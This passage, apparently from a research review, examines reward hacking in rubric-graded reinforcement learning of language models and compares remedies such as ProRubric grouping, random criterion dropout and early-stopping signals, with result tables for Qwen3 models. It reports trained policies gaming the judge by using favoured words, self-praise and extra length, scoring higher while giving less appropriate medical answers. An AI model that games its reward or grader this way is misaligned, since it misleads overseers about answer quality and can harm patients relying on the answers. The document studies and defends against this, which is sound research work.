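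The policy usually took longer to discover tricks that were rare in good answers. In training on instruction following, it began to exploit a preference for certain words at about step 116 and a preference for self-praise at about step 478. The favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, while self-praise was less common in them. If this pattern holds more widely, preferences for features such as headings and safety warnings could be especially risky because good answers often contain them.

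### Remedies tested in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether changing how the verdicts combine can prevent the damage. Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each of which earns points only if the answer meets all of its criteria. With $q_i$ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde w_k$ the total weight of group $I_k$, the reward is

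$$R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}.$$

Suppose three equally weighted checks pass independently. If their rewards are summed, making one check more likely to pass raises the expected reward by the same amount regardless of the other two. If they are grouped, so that an answer earns their combined weight only when all three pass, the same improvement raises the expected reward by 2.43 times as much as under the sum when the other two each pass 90% of the time, but by only 0.03 times as much when they each pass 10% of the time. The policy therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion while failing the hard ones in the same group.

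ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care. The table shows the medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
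| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating from 1 to 10 after reading all criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The weighted sum, the groups and the single rating use the same judge model, prompts and criteria, so comparing them isolates fairly well how the reward combines the criteria. A single rating did as well as ProRubric, and it also had the advantage in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Removing the failure clauses lowered ProRubric's appropriateness score by 2.3 points, about as much as results varied between training runs. The clauses had a clearer effect on the edited answers, where recommending a needless high-risk test raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8.

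Every trained version in the table still did much worse on appropriateness than the untrained model. ProRubric adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can still raise the reward, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Merging everything into one group didn't help further. Appropriateness was 36.9, but about two thirds of the time all the answers to a prompt received the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal.

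A program could apply the same grouping to verdicts from separate threads. This would keep the judging of each criterion separate without rewarding each one individually. In the published test, however, the judge gave one verdict for each group.

Yang and colleagues keep the weighted sum and randomly leave out some of the criteria at each step. All the answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. If $\delta_k$ is an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the average for that prompt, and each criterion has probability $f$ of being left out, the answer's lead $u$ over the average has

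$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose one summary leads by 2 points on a single criterion and another leads by half a point on each of four. With $f = 0.5$, both have an expected lead of 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The reward for a large lead on one criterion is therefore less reliable than the reward for a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works but haven't shown that it is the mechanism.

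The table gives the scores from Claude for Qwen3-8B. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

This comparison keeps the judge, the data and the number of judge calls the same, but each setting had only one training run. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping criteria independently. If three criteria repeat one requirement, independent dropping at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Reweighting the criteria instead, to emphasise those on which the sampled answers differed most, lowered the late medical score to 27.0. Tripling the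 weights of the critical criteria didn't help in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* either, so reweighting looks like a poor defence.

In science, stopping earlier would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the score peaked at 67.5, ten points above the best late score. Choosing the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates that advantage, but the difference is large. Stopping early requires a good held-out judge. Claude cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but expensive for scoring every training answer.

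Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops getting closer to the likelihood with the rubric, further training is probably no longer teaching the policy to meet the rubric. In all four runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score. That is useful but imprecise, since 100 steps is a large margin when a score peaks as early as step 200, as one policy's did on HealthBench.

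Other methods are designed to fix the reward before the policy can exploit it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) presents RLR³, which gives the judge only the context it needs for each criterion, to prevent unintended shortcuts. This is close to the idea behind separate threads, but none of these studies trains one policy on separate calls and another on a joint call while keeping everything else the same, including the criteria, judge and formula. Such a test would also need a held-out judge to score both policies throughout training.
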